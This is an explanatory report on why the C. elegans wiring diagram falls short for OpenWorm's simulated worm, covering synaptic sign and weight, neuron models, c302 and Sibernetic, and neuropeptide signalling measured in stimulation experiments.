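# Why the known connectome was not enough: the scientific limits of OpenWorm's simulated worm

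## What the wiring diagram shows and what OpenWorm built from it

OpenWorm is an open-science project, launched in 2011, whose volunteers and academic collaborators want to simulate the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* on a computer, from its nerve cells to the bending of its body. The worm is transparent, about a millimetre long, and lives in soil, where it eats bacteria. Almost all of this work concerns the adult hermaphrodite, the self-fertilising sex, which has 959 body cells. Of these, 302 are neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain. Biologists have named all 302 and can find the same cells again from one worm to the next.

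In 1986 John White and colleagues published a 340-page account of how these neurons connect, traced from electron microscope images. Neuroscientists call such a map a connectome. Varshney and colleagues (2011) and Cook and colleagues (2019) have since revised it, and Witvliet and colleagues (2021) added a series of maps that follow the worm's growth. Larson, Gleeson and Brown wrote in *Connectome to behaviour*, their 2018 introduction to a journal issue on modelling the worm, that predicting its behaviour from the wiring diagram had been "an enduring challenge" since the first map appeared.

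### What the microscope recorded

White's group cut worms into very thin slices, photographed them and followed each neuron's fibres from slice to slice. They could recognise two types of junction. At a chemical synapse, one neuron releases a transmitter that acts on receptors of the next. A gap junction is a channel that joins two cells and lets electrical current pass directly between them.

The images were good enough for Brittin and colleagues to remeasure them decades later. *celegans_contactome*, Peixoto's entry in a catalogue of network data, describes what they extracted from the nerve ring, the dense bundle of fibres in the head that serves as the worm's brain. For each pair of cells, they recorded the area of membrane contact, the number of slices in which the cells touch, and the number in which a synapse or gap junction joins them. Some connections appear on only one side of the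 nerve ring, so they also sorted connections by how many of four sides contained them (left and right, in one larva and one adult), which gives some indication of how much the anatomy varies.

The wiring diagram lacks most of the physiology. An image of a synapse does not show its sign (whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron) or its weight (how strongly it does so). Larger or more numerous contacts may well be stronger, but only a recording can confirm that. The anatomy also does not show which ion channels are in a neuron's membrane, and those channels determine how its voltage responds to a signal. Many worm neurons respond with a graded potential, a voltage change that varies continuously in size, whereas a typical neuron in a larger animal fires an all-or-none action potential.

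Some signals don't cross a synapse. Neurons release neuropeptides (small protein-like molecules) and monoamines such as serotonin, which diffuse to cells some distance away. This is called extrasynaptic signalling. These molecules can change how neurons and synapses respond for seconds or longer (neuromodulation), but the route they take is not a physical connection that a microscope can detect. The slices also come from dead animals, so they contain no record of neural activity.

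In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2011 discussion on the forum LessWrong, David Dalrymple, then a graduate student at MIT working on the worm, compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols removed and only the wires left. The comparison is right about what is missing but slightly too harsh, because the map also gives the number and size of the contacts, and biologists have worked out from other evidence which transmitter many of the neurons release.

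### What would count as an emulated worm

An emulation is a simulation meant to reproduce a particular nervous system's internal activity as well as its outward behaviour. This is much harder than making a model worm crawl, because crawling is a wave of bends running from head to tail, and a programmer can produce that wave in many ways without modelling the worm's neurons.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe, Hu and Tuthill (2026) connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked very realistically, so training could evidently make up for a nervous system from the wrong animal. The researchers call the result "biologically meaningless".

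A model presented as an emulation must therefore also pass tests inside the nervous system. Its neurons should be active when the worm's are. Experimenters usually check this by calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein indicates the calcium level inside the cell. This measure is indirect and slower than voltage. Silencing or stimulating the same neuron in the model and the worm should also have the same effects in both. Without that test, a modeller could match a set of recordings and still be wrong about which neuron drives which.

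OpenWorm's stated aims lean towards behaviour. In *The OpenWorm Project* (2015), Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues wrote that the first long-term goal was for the simulation to "functionally reproduce the behaviour" of the normal worm in a variety of environments. The project's first overview, *OpenWorm* (Szigeti and colleagues, 2014), was more modest and described a framework for building a family of worm models, each suited to its own question. The current design document for the nervous system, *DD002* (2026), makes movement the primary criterion. Speed, wavelength, frequency, amplitude and the distinction between crawling and swimming should fall within 15% of measurements from real worms. Agreement with calcium recordings comes second. A contributor who changes the network is supposed to show a correlation above 0.5 between the model's neuron-to-neuron correlations and the recorded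 ones.

The stricter standard came from outsiders interested in whole-brain emulation, the proposal to copy a person's brain into software. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had published a technical roadmap for it in 2008, but the human brain is so large that it was hard to tell whether the field was advancing. The opening post of the LessWrong discussion was therefore about the worm. Its wiring had been known for 25 years, and computers had been able to handle 302 neurons for at least as long, so one might have expected a finished emulation by then. The writer found three attempts at a complete simulation, none of which had got very far, and concluded that emulating a human was probably hundreds of years off.

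Dalrymple was far more optimistic, despite having just explained why the connectome was of little help. The plan was to disturb individual neurons thousands of times using light, record the effect on the rest, and use a statistical model to choose the next disturbance. Dalrymple expected to finish in two or three years and would be "Extremely Suprised" [sic] if the problem were still open in 2020. Dalrymple gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation would exist by June 2014 and a 99.8% chance by the start of 2020. Another user registered both forecasts on a prediction-tracking site, where they were later judged wrong. Dalrymple had declined to write an objective test of success, so the forecasts were somewhat imprecise.

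An OpenWorm contributor replied to the sceptics in the same thread that the unknown signs of synapses are "known unknowns". The contributor argued that a modeller can use provisional values, replace them when someone measures the real ones, and meanwhile learn from the model which measurements are missing. This is a reasonable way to organise research, but a running simulation may behave as it does because of the provisional values.

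### The nervous system and the body

The two main parts of OpenWorm's simulation are c302, which generates models of the neurons and muscles, and Sibernetic, which simulates the body and its surroundings. Gleeson, Lung and colleagues (2018) designed c302 so that users can choose which cells to include, from a single connected pair to the whole nervous system, and how much detail to give them, from simple units that fire at a threshold to cells with ion channels and branching fibres. They built it this way because nobody knew how much detail the worm's behaviour requires. At every level of detail, all neurons share one set of cell parameters and all muscles share another.

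Sibernetic models the worm and the fluid or gel around it as many particles that push and pull on one another. Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *OpenWorm*, describe how Sibernetic works with c302. c302 uses the activity of the neurons to calculate the voltage of the body-wall muscles, then uses the voltage to calculate the calcium inside each muscle. Sibernetic converts the calcium into a contracting force and calculates how the body bends. Researchers can compare the resulting movement with film of real worms.

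In that version, the developers set the neurons' voltage dynamics by hand. Information ran only from nerves to body, so the simulated nervous system received no signals about the body's bending or about touch. Sarma and colleagues wrote that a prototype could already drive the body from the connectome, but that its level of detail was "inadequate for biological research".

### The crawling circuit of 2018

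OpenWorm's best-documented work with c302 is a model of forward crawling. Gleeson and colleagues presented it to illustrate the software, and David Lung, who worked on it, described it more fully in his Vienna master's thesis (Lung 2018, in *OpenWorm*). The model contains 39 of the worm's 302 neurons. Two are command neurons, the left and right AVB cells, which are active while the worm moves forward. Eighteen are B-type motor neurons, of which seven (DB1 to DB7) excite muscles on the dorsal (back) side and eleven (VB1 to VB11) excite muscles on the ventral (belly) side. The other nineteen are D-type motor neurons (DD and VD), which inhibit muscles.

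An active DB neuron contracts the nearby dorsal muscles and excites VD neurons, which relax the ventral muscles opposite. It also inhibits the DD neurons that would otherwise relax the dorsal muscles. The body then curves towards its back. VB neurons do the same in mirror image. The worm crawls if the two sides alternate and each bend passes to the next segment.

The wiring came mostly from the WormWiring project's connectome. The modellers acknowledged that the rest was assumption. They gave every synaptic connection the same weight, however many contacts the map recorded. c302 normally treats a synapse as excitatory unless the sending neuron releases the transmitter GABA, and under that rule DB neurons would excite DD neurons. The circuit needed the opposite, so Lung added a setting to override the sign. Gleeson and colleagues called their choices of sign "preliminary assumptions" that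 needed experimental validation.

The modellers supplied the rhythm from outside the network. They injected a steady current into the AVB neurons to keep them active, in place of the neurons that would normally drive them. They injected periodic pulses into DB1 and VB1, the first B-type neurons on each side, to stand in for a hypothetical central pattern generator (a circuit that produces a rhythm by itself). In a sample of the input code, Lung gives DB1 pulses of 3 picoamperes that last 250 milliseconds and start 800 milliseconds apart. The model lacked the neurons that control the head muscles, so the modellers sent pulses directly to the first seven muscles in each of the four rows, 28 in all, and adjusted the delays until the head kept time with the rest of the body.

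In a real worm, a bend passes from segment to segment with the help of stretch receptors, which sense the bend in front and excite the motor neurons behind it. The model had no such feedback from a body, so the modellers added excitatory links between neighbouring B-type neurons to imitate it.

Gleeson and colleagues ran this network for five seconds and saw waves of muscle activity travel from head to tail, as they do in a crawling worm. This shows that a circuit with roughly this layout can carry a rhythm down the body once someone supplies the rhythm and chooses suitable signs, but not that the connectome generates crawling. In the modellers' defence, biologists had not settled where the worm's rhythm comes from, and Lung notes that rival models of locomotion differ mainly over whether a pattern generator exists and where it is.

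### The project in early 2026

OpenWorm's modelling roadmap, a draft created on 19 February 2026 and still awaiting the founder's approval, lists what works today: 302 identical neurons, 95 body-wall muscles, a body of about 100,000 particles, and coupled runs of nervous system and body lasting 15 milliseconds (OpenWorm, 2026). The developers state that the simulated worm's speed, body curvature and wave frequency are within 15% of those of normal worms, but they list automated validation as missing because the toolbox for comparing movement is broken. The design document, dated five days earlier, lists the scripts for extracting the simulated worm's path and comparing it with real recordings as still to be created if not already present.

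Lung gives the worm's average crawling rhythm as about 0.5 hertz, or one cycle every two seconds, with a wavelength of about 0.8 millimetres. A 15-millisecond run therefore covers less than 1% of a cycle, in which the wave would advance about 6 micrometres along a body a millimetre long. Such a run is long enough to show that the muscles receive a signal and pull, and that the body begins to deform without the program crashing, but it is too short to show a bend travelling from head to tail or to measure a crawling frequency.

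Short runs can also mislead. When Lung tuned a smaller network by hand, half-second runs showed a wave passing neatly from neck to tail. Two-second runs showed only one complete wave, because the motor neurons had not yet settled into a steady pattern.

Some simulations have run for longer than 15 milliseconds. The five-second simulation of 2018 covers two and a half crawling cycles, but it models nerves and muscles without the body. Lung also reports forward crawling in the simulated body, which must have taken far more than 15 milliseconds to be recognisable. The roadmap reports that the video software runs out of memory on simulations longer than two seconds, which would be an unlikely problem if 15 milliseconds were the limit. The 15-millisecond figure therefore probably describes the standard demonstration.

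The 15% claim is harder to support. OpenWorm cites the two 2018 papers for this milestone, but neither Gleeson's group nor Sarma's reported a percentage agreement with filmed worms. At the end of that year, Lung wrote that the feature for comparing simulated and real movement was still under development. Someone may have made the comparison later with a working toolbox, but until OpenWorm publishes the run and the measurements, the figure is better read as a target.

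The roadmap's targets were working automated validation by mid-June 2026 and 128 distinct neuron classes, in place of identical neurons, by September. It gives no dates for some entire phases of the work. OpenWorm still says on an undated page of its website, "You can't download the whole virtual worm, we're not quite there yet!" The design document lists three approximations in the default model: every neuron uses ion channels borrowed from a model of worm muscle, every chemical synapse has the same strength, and every neuron is a single sphere with one voltage throughout.

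## Setting the sign and strength of connections and the response of each neuron

Before anyone can run the connectome on a computer, they have to turn it into equations and give every term a number. In c302's default version, each neuron has one voltage, V, which changes according to

C · dV/dt = I(leak) + I(K slow) + I(K fast) + I(Ca) + I(syn) + I(gap) + I(ext)

C is the membrane's capacitance, the charge it stores per volt. The first four currents on the right flow through ion channels in the neuron's own membrane: a leak channel that is always open, two potassium channels and a calcium channel. I(syn) comes from chemical synapses, I(gap) comes from gap junctions, and I(ext) is any current the modeller injects. The wiring diagram shows which neurons contribute to I(syn) and I(gap), and through how many contacts. The other numbers have to come from experiments or guesses.

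### Sign

OpenWorm calculates the current through a chemical synapse from three quantities:

I(syn) = g · s · (E − V)

In this form a positive current raises the receiving neuron's voltage. The conductance g is how easily current passes when the synapse is fully open, and s is the fraction that is open at a given moment. E is the reversal potential, the voltage towards which the open synapse pulls the receiving neuron. A synapse excites if E is well above the neuron's resting voltage and inhibits if E is below it, so a modeller sets the sign by choosing E.

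c302's rule that only GABA inhibits depends on the sending neuron alone. But a transmitter's effect also depends on the receptor it binds to. Some acetylcholine receptors admit positive ions, which excite the cell, while others admit chloride, a negative ion, which inhibits it.

The connection from SAAD, a neuron involved in turning, to the sensory neuron OLL shows how c302's rule can fail. The rule would make this connection excitatory. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated single neurons with light in living worms and recorded the others by calcium imaging. When they stimulated SAAD, OLL became less active. SAAD releases acetylcholine, and OLL has a chloride channel that acetylcholine opens.

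A better method is to look at both ends of the synapse. In *Synaptic polarity and sign-balance prediction using gene expression data*, Fenyves, Szilágyi and colleagues (2020) listed 62 worm genes for receptors that are themselves ion channels. Fourteen of these are for receptors that reverse the usual pattern, letting acetylcholine or glutamate inhibit or GABA excite. For each connection, the researchers noted which transmitter the sending neuron releases and which matching receptor genes are active in the receiving neuron. They called the synapse excitatory if all the matching genes were for exciting channels, inhibitory if all were for inhibiting channels, and "complex" if there were both.

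They report a prediction for 73% of the worm's 20,589 chemical synapses: 9,070 excitatory, 2,580 inhibitory and 3,413 complex. A modeller cannot enter "complex" as a sign, so the method gives a usable sign for 11,650 synapses, or about 57% of the total.

Fenyves and colleagues then compared their predictions with published experiments on 12 connections between neurons. Their method gave the opposite sign for one. Prediction from the transmitter alone, which is close to c302's rule, gave the opposite sign for six, as many as random guessing would be expected to. The sample is small, however, and experimenters may have tended to study unusual connections.

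The complex synapses are harder to resolve because 85 neurons have active genes for both exciting and inhibiting receptors for the same transmitter. The two receptor types may be at different synapses on the same cell, so that one sender excites it and another inhibits it. The cell may also make different receptors at different times, for example as the worm learns or ages. An active gene shows that a cell could make a receptor, but not where the receptor is. Harris, Wytock and Kovács extended this approach in *Computational Inference of Synaptic Polarities in Neuronal Networks* (2022). They modelled how pairs of transmitters and receptors determine sign, and added 356 signs to 1,752 that they treated as known.

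Gene data can also mislead when a neuron releases signals with opposing effects. The sensory neuron AFD can inhibit the interneuron AIY through glutamate, but Randi and colleagues report that the connection is excitatory because of a neuropeptide. Fenyves's group left neuropeptides out because they mostly act more slowly and away from synapses. Even a complete list of fast receptors would therefore give the wrong sign for this pair.

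Measuring signs directly is slow. According to the methods chapter *Electrophysiological Methods for Caenorhabditis elegans Neurobiology*, electrical recording requires dissecting the worm, while calcium imaging works in an intact animal but seldom reveals inhibition. One reason is that a neuron that is already quiet cannot become visibly quieter. Randi's group found that 11% of the functional connections they detected (effects of one neuron on another, by any route) were inhibitory. They regard this as a lower bound for the same reason. They also found that the sign of a response sometimes varied between trials and animals.

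### Weight

The obvious estimate of a synapse's strength is the number of contacts between the two neurons, since more contacts give the transmitter more places to act. In 2018, Gleeson and colleagues made this the default in their software c302, which multiplies a baseline conductance by the number of contacts in the connectome. In their example network of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, a pair with one contact has a conductance of 0.01 nanosiemens (nS), and a pair with 13 contacts has 0.13 nS.

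In the 2026 design document, however, OpenWorm sets a uniform strength of 0.09 nS for chemical synapses. The two accounts would agree if 0.09 nS were the baseline for a single contact, but then the weights would not be uniform. The 2018 crawling circuit also left out contact number, so c302's best-documented result does not depend on its ability to scale weights by contacts.

A simple calculation shows how much these choices matter. c302's generic neuron is a sphere 5 micrometres across with a leak conductance of about 0.0039 nS, which pulls its voltage towards −50 millivolts (mV). Suppose that a synapse of 0.09 nS is one-tenth open, giving 0.009 nS, and ignore the other channels. The neuron then settles at the average of the reversal potentials, weighted by conductance:

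V = (0.0039 × (−50) + 0.009 × E) / (0.0039 + 0.009)

The reversal potentials in the table, 0 mV for an excitatory synapse and −80 mV for an inhibitory one, are illustrative and do not come from c302.

| Open synapses | Voltage at which the neuron settles |
|---|---|
| None | −50 mV |
| One excitatory (0.009 nS) | −15 mV |
| One inhibitory (0.009 nS) | −71 mV |
| One excitatory, doubled (0.018 nS) | −9 mV |
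| One excitatory and one inhibitory (0.009 nS each) | −42 mV |
| The same pair, with the inhibitory synapse doubled | −53 mV |

For a single synapse, the sign matters far more than the weight. Reversing the sign moves the voltage by 56 mV, while doubling the excitatory weight moves it by only 6 mV. But most neurons receive many inputs, so a modeller who has every sign right but the wrong weights could still get the direction of the neuron's response wrong. With equal weights, the last pair of synapses leaves the neuron above its resting voltage, but doubling the inhibitory weight takes it below.

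### Estimating both from recordings

Another option is to work backwards from recorded activity. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, did this for 15 neurons that control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. Each neuron's activity x, measured by calcium imaging, follows

τ · dx(i)/dt = f(x(i)) + β · Σ W(ij) · (x(j) − x(i)) + Σ A(ij) · σ(x(j))

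The function f describes how the neuron behaves by itself. It gives the neuron two stable states, one low and one high, and includes an offset that differs between neurons. The W terms represent gap junctions, with relative weights from the connectome. The A terms represent chemical synapses and can be positive or negative. The function σ removes negative values from its input, so a sending neuron has an effect through these synapses only when its activity is above a certain level. A is zero where the connectome shows no synapse.

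The recordings give x and its rate of change. Once the researchers choose β, the only unknowns are the synaptic weights and the offsets, which they can estimate by linear regression. They ran the regression separately for each of 22 recordings and averaged the results. They then simulated the 15 neurons while feeding in the recorded activity of up to 112 others that connect to them.

The simulated neurons switched irregularly between forward and backward states, much as the real ones did. A state lasted 12 to 20 seconds on average, both in the simulation and in the recording that the researchers show in most detail.

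The fitted signs agree only partly with those from gene data. Morrison and Young found, as Fenyves's group had, that the forward neurons AVB and RIB inhibit the reversal neurons AVE and AIB. But the connection from RIM to AVA is inhibitory in their fit and excitatory in the gene data. Studies also disagree about the effect of RIM on AVB, which is excitatory according to Fenyves's group and inhibitory according to Pirri and Alkema (2012). In an earlier computational model, most of the interneurons in the locomotion circuit were inhibitory.

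Morrison and Young conclude that switching must be very robust, since their model produces it despite these disagreements. They may be right, but the result also makes switching weak evidence for any particular set of signs. Part of the timing may also come from the recorded inputs, because many neurons outside the core group are active in step with the worm's movements. A regression on natural activity can also attribute the effect of a neuron that the microscope missed to one that it recorded. Stimulation avoids some of these problems. But when Randi's group fitted signs and weights to their stimulation data, the connectome still predicted the responses poorly.

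### Gap junctions

A gap junction needs no sign. Current flows from the neuron with the higher voltage to the one with the lower, and OpenWorm calculates it as

I(gap) = g · (V(neighbour) − V)

with g set at 0.01 nS throughout. This is small compared with a fully open chemical synapse but more than twice the leak. If a neighbour stays at −20 mV, a single junction pulls the resting neuron in the earlier example from −50 to about −28 mV.

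Gap junctions may keep groups of neurons synchronized. When Morrison and Young removed the chemical synapses from their model, the forward neurons stayed synchronized but no longer switched clearly between states. When they removed the gap junctions, the neurons switched sharply but not together. Morrison and Young treat this as a hypothesis about the worm, since nobody has done the equivalent experiment in the animal.

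The equation has three limitations. A junction that microscopists missed has a conductance of zero, and under OpenWorm's rules, contributors should not add connections to the published map. The equation also makes current flow equally well in both directions, and OpenWorm uses this symmetry to test whether a junction has been modelled correctly. An accurate model of a junction that conducts better in one direction, as some do in other animals, would fail this test. Finally, g is constant, so the modelled junction cannot strengthen or weaken as the worm's state changes. Randi's group found that responses varied between trials and animals, and they suspect that the worm's state and recent history were among the causes. But they measured signals arriving by all routes together, so their results do not show whether the gap junctions had changed.

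### The response of each neuron

In the simplest common model of a neuron, called integrate-and-fire, the neuron adds up its inputs, sends a pulse when its voltage reaches a threshold, and then resets. c302's two most basic levels of detail use this model. It suits most worm neurons badly because their voltage controls transmitter release continuously. A small rise in voltage can affect the next neuron without crossing any threshold, but an integrate-and-fire neuron would send nothing. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020*, Larson, an OpenWorm co-founder, thought such models were unlikely to be enough to describe how the worm processes information.

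c302's default therefore uses graded synapses. The open fraction s changes according to

ds/dt = k · S · (1 − s) − s/τ

where S rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the sending neuron's voltage increases, k sets how fast the synapse opens, and τ sets how fast it closes. With OpenWorm's default values, S is one-half at 0 mV, about 0.12 at −10 mV and about 0.88 at +10 mV (taking the curve to be the standard logistic function). This is graded, but over a narrow range. Morrison and Young cite recordings in which a real neuron, RMD, rests near −70 mV and has a second stable level near −35 mV. At −35 mV, S would be below 0.001, so a c302 neuron with RMD's voltages would transmit almost nothing in either state.

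Some worm neurons fire action potentials. OpenWorm's *DD001* (2026), an earlier version of the design document, rejected integrate-and-fire models, saying that worm neurons "do not fire action potentials". But its reference list includes a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, who found all-or-none action potentials in AWA, a neuron that detects smells. Ten days later, *DD027* (2026) proposed more detailed models for some neurons because treating the cell as a single sphere misses AWA's action potentials.

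The single sphere is probably not the whole problem, since c302's spherical neuron can fire too. In OpenWorm's guide to the software, *The c302 modelling framework for C. elegans*, the developers inject pulses of current into the generic neuron and it produces spikes. When they raise the leak conductance from 0.005 to 0.02 millisiemens per square centimetre, the spikes disappear. The code labels both values "BlindGuess", and the lower one is still the default in the 2026 design document. The same change would move the neuron in the earlier example, with its one excitatory synapse, from −15 to −32 mV. The generic neuron can fire when most worm neurons would not, and nobody has fitted it to the worm neuron that does fire.

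The other channels come from Boyle and Cohen's (2008) muscle model, which is based on recordings from the worm's body wall. OpenWorm borrowed from it because few recordings from neurons were available at the time, and there are still few. According to OpenWorm's roadmap, about 20 neurons have measured conductances. According to its design document, about 121 of the 128 neuron classes have no patch-clamp data (recordings through a glass electrode sealed to the membrane).

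OpenWorm plans to fill the gap with gene data. Its developers want to use the 20 or so measured neurons to work out how the activity of about 100 ion-channel genes relates to conductance, then apply the result to all 128 neuron classes. They consider this the riskiest science among their early modelling phases. With so few neurons and so many genes, the relationship will be hard to determine. For neurons with recordings, the tests are strict. The model's resting voltage, for example, must be within 5 mV of the measured one. For the rest, contributors only have to check that the model neuron behaves as expected from its gene activity. Since the model's conductances also come from gene activity, a model neuron could pass this check and still be wrong.

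### Larson's reply

In 2011 the blogger jefftk asked Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist interested in whole-brain emulation, about simulating the worm. Hayworth passed on the view of David Hall, who runs the WormAtlas website, that nobody should spend time on it with the existing data because too little was known about how the worm's neurons and synapses work. For many synapses, it was not even known whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. jefftk (2011) published Hayworth's answer and Larson's reply in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*.

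Larson argued that biologists already knew more about the worm than about any comparable part of a mammal's brain. He wrote that methods for finding the signs of synapses existed, but that funding agencies had little interest in applying them to the worm. Modellers could treat the signs as the "known unknowns" of the LessWrong discussion and fill them in once they were measured.

c302 answers Hall's advice well because modellers can switch to another connectome by changing one setting, or adjust a single connection without rebuilding the rest, so they can incorporate new measurements. But progress has been slow. Larson told Open Philanthropy in 2019 or 2020 that no model yet captured even half of the biological behaviour of the worm's nervous system, partly because researchers were only just becoming able to measure it well enough.

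The reply works less well if a synapse has no single sign to fill in. For the 3,413 complex synapses, the right sign may depend on where the receptors are or on when someone measures it. The connection from AFD to AIY raises a different problem. Marking it as excitatory could give the right response in a normal worm, but the simulated signal would pass through a fast synapse instead of a neuropeptide. AFD would therefore still excite AIY even in a simulated worm that cannot release the peptide.

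## Adding signals that travel outside the synapses

The peptide that lets AFD excite AIY is one of more than 300 neuropeptides in the worm. Neurons cut neuropeptides from larger proteins, pack them into dense-core vesicles (membrane sacs that look dark under an electron microscope) and release them when calcium rises inside the cell. Monoamines, which include serotonin, dopamine, octopamine and tyramine, can leave the cell by the same route. Both kinds of molecule can affect any neuron they reach that has a matching receptor.

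Neuropeptides usually act on G protein-coupled receptors, which start chemical reactions inside the cell that open, close or otherwise change separate ion channels. In the voltage equation from the last section, a synapse adds a current, while a modulator changes the conductances that set the other currents, so the neuron can respond differently to the same input. The effect can be large. Changing only the leak conductance stopped c302's generic neuron from spiking.

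Monoamines come from relatively few neurons. In *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016) inferred their likely targets from gene data and found a star-shaped network in which a few hubs signal to many other cells. Peptides are far more widespread. According to Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, the worm has at least 159 genes for the proteins that peptides come from, and about 150 genes for their known or likely receptors, which is roughly as many receptor genes as humans have.

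### One wiring diagram, several circuits

Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who study small nervous systems, argued in *From the connectome to brain function* (2013) that one wiring diagram can contain several circuits. Modulators determine which circuit is working at a given time by strengthening some connections and weakening others. The diagram still shows the possible routes, but a researcher also has to know which modulators are present to tell which routes are in use.

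Marder's own evidence came from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that drives the muscles of a crustacean's stomach. Marder found that this circuit changes its activity in direct response to various modulators, according to the review *Women in Neuroscience*. Diao, Elliott and colleagues traced the targets of the modulators that control how a fruit fly pupa sheds its old cuticle, and found that these targets form ordered layers of the network (*Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network*, 2017).

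The best example in the worm is its search for food. A dwelling worm moves slowly, reverses often and turns sharply, while a roaming worm moves fast in long, straight runs. Either state can last for minutes, and the worm has the same wiring in both. OpenWorm's *DD006* (2026), a design document for adding neuropeptides to the simulation, attributes the switch to neuropeptides and serotonin, and argues that fast synapses alone cannot explain it. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, recorded activity across the brain together with behaviour, and found that the relationship between the two changed for some neurons when the worm's state changed.

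A network with fixed connections can also switch states without a modulator, as Morrison and Young's model did. But the model's states typically lasted well under a minute, so a slower process probably keeps a worm roaming for longer.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

If modulators and other unmapped signals matter, a model built from the wiring alone should mispredict which neurons affect which. Randi and colleagues tested this across the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons contain a protein that activates them in response to light, a calcium indicator, and coloured markers for telling the cells apart. They held each worm still under a microscope for up to 40 minutes. Every 30 seconds they aimed a half-second train of light pulses at one neuron, usually picked at random, and recorded the others.

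The researchers measured 23,433 pairs of neurons in 113 worms, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. To decide whether a pair was functionally connected, they compared the second neuron's activity after they stimulated the first with its activity in recordings without stimulation, and corrected for the large number of pairs. Only 1,310 pairs, about 6%, passed. They also tested for pairs that reliably fail to respond, but many pairs passed neither test, so the other 94% cannot all be counted as silent.

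Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other than neurons several steps apart, but a large fraction of directly connected pairs passed the test for no response. Some of these pairs may have had very weak connections, because Randi's group counted two neurons as connected if even one contact between them appeared in any of four worms' connectomes.

A signal can also reach a neuron by many indirect routes, so comparing responses with direct connections alone would not fairly test how well the anatomy predicts them. The researchers therefore modeled the whole network. They took the connection weights from the numbers of synaptic contacts and the signs from the gene data of Fenyves and colleagues, treating ambiguous synapses as excitatory. Then they injected current into one simulated neuron at a time and calculated the peak response of every other neuron.

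Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured responses, but the model failed to predict the sizes of the responses. Its R² across all pairs was below 0, which is worse than predicting the average response for every pair. Fitting the signs and weights of the existing connections in the wiring diagram to the measurements improved the agreement but left it poor, so wrong signs and weights were probably not the whole problem.

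They also recorded spontaneous activity in other worms and tried to predict which neurons' activity rises and falls together. Contact counts alone predicted this badly, and the anatomical model did somewhat better. The best predictions came from the measured responses, which the researchers turned into mathematical functions relating each neuron's activity to that of the stimulated neuron. These predictions were much better when only six selected neurons drove the simulated activity. Choosing the best six inflates the result a little, but the researchers gave the anatomical model the same choice, and it did best when every neuron was driven.

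Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) grouped closely linked neurons into modules, first using the wiring and then using the measured responses. They report in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* that the two sets of modules mostly differ, except in the pharynx. Andrew Leifer, who led both studies, still says in The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* that "most signaling is happening along the wires", because the wiring predicts most responses once modellers have fitted it to recordings.

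### Worms with impaired vesicle release

To look for signals outside the wiring, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 unc-31 mutants. These worms lack a protein that dense-core vesicles need to release their contents, but their ordinary synapses should still work, so a response that occurs in normal worms but not in the mutants probably depends on dense-core vesicles.

The mutants still had many functional connections, but a smaller proportion of their neuron pairs were connected than in normal worms. The anatomical model also matched the mutants better than it matched normal worms, as expected if extrasynaptic signals had caused some of its errors. The match was still poor, so most of the mismatch may have other causes.

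The most detailed case is RID, a neuron with few and weak outgoing synapses. When the researchers stimulated RID, the sensory neurons URX, ADL and AWB responded strongly in normal worms, but their responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. The anatomical model had predicted no response in any of these three neurons. The shortest wired routes from RID take two or three steps and rely on single-contact synapses that appear in only one of the four connectomes. All three neurons also have receptors for peptides that RID makes. One weakness is that the researchers included trials in which they could not confirm that RID had become active, because it was too dim to track reliably.

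They then searched the whole dataset for pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms and reliably unresponsive in the mutants. They found 53, which they regard as candidates for purely extrasynaptic signalling. In one pair, the pharyngeal neuron M3L excites the head neuron URYVL, though they share no synapse or gap junction. In another, the right AVD neuron excites the left one. Three of the four connectomes show no connection between them, and the fourth shows only a very weak gap junction.

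The 53 pairs are about 4% of the 1,310, but the true share is probably higher. Each pair had to pass two strict tests, and the search would miss neurons that communicate by both a synapse and a peptide. However, the protein missing from the mutants also helps release monoamines, so the mutant results alone cannot establish that a signal was a peptide.

The worms were also abnormally slow. Even before they were immobilised, they crawled at about 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. An immobilised animal cannot roam or dwell, and a 30-second recording window is too short to capture changes that take minutes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the slow modulation that Bargmann and Marder had in mind.

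Many of the 1,310 functional connections may be indirect, so they are not a corrected wiring diagram. The comparison with anatomy also depends on the model's assumed time constants and response curves, and errors in these would make the wiring look less informative than it is. The RID result is less vulnerable to such errors, because the lack of a strong wired route is visible without any model.

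### Inferring which neurons could exchange peptides

Randi's group measured effects without identifying the molecules behind them. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues started with the molecules and worked out who could signal to whom. For each matching peptide and receptor, they calculated

A(ij) = P(i) · R(j)

where P(i) is 1 if neuron i has an active gene for the peptide and R(j) is 1 if neuron j has an active gene for the receptor. Otherwise each is 0. They removed links between neurons that they judged too far apart and added up the rest.

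The matches came from a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 combinations of peptide and receptor, in 461 of which the peptide activated the receptor. Ripoll-Sánchez's group kept those in which a concentration of 500 nanomolar or less produced half the maximum response, which left 92 pairings of a peptide gene with a receptor gene. They used the strictest available threshold for gene activity, which probably misses some neurons but reduces false links.

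Deciding how far a peptide can travel was harder. The researchers examined 23 receptors that each respond to a single peptide, and found that 21 were active in at least one neuron that does not touch any neuron making that peptide. They concluded that peptides must travel beyond neighbouring cells. In doing so they assumed that neurons rarely make receptors they cannot use, which is plausible. Imaging studies had already suggested that peptides cross between layers of the nerve ring.

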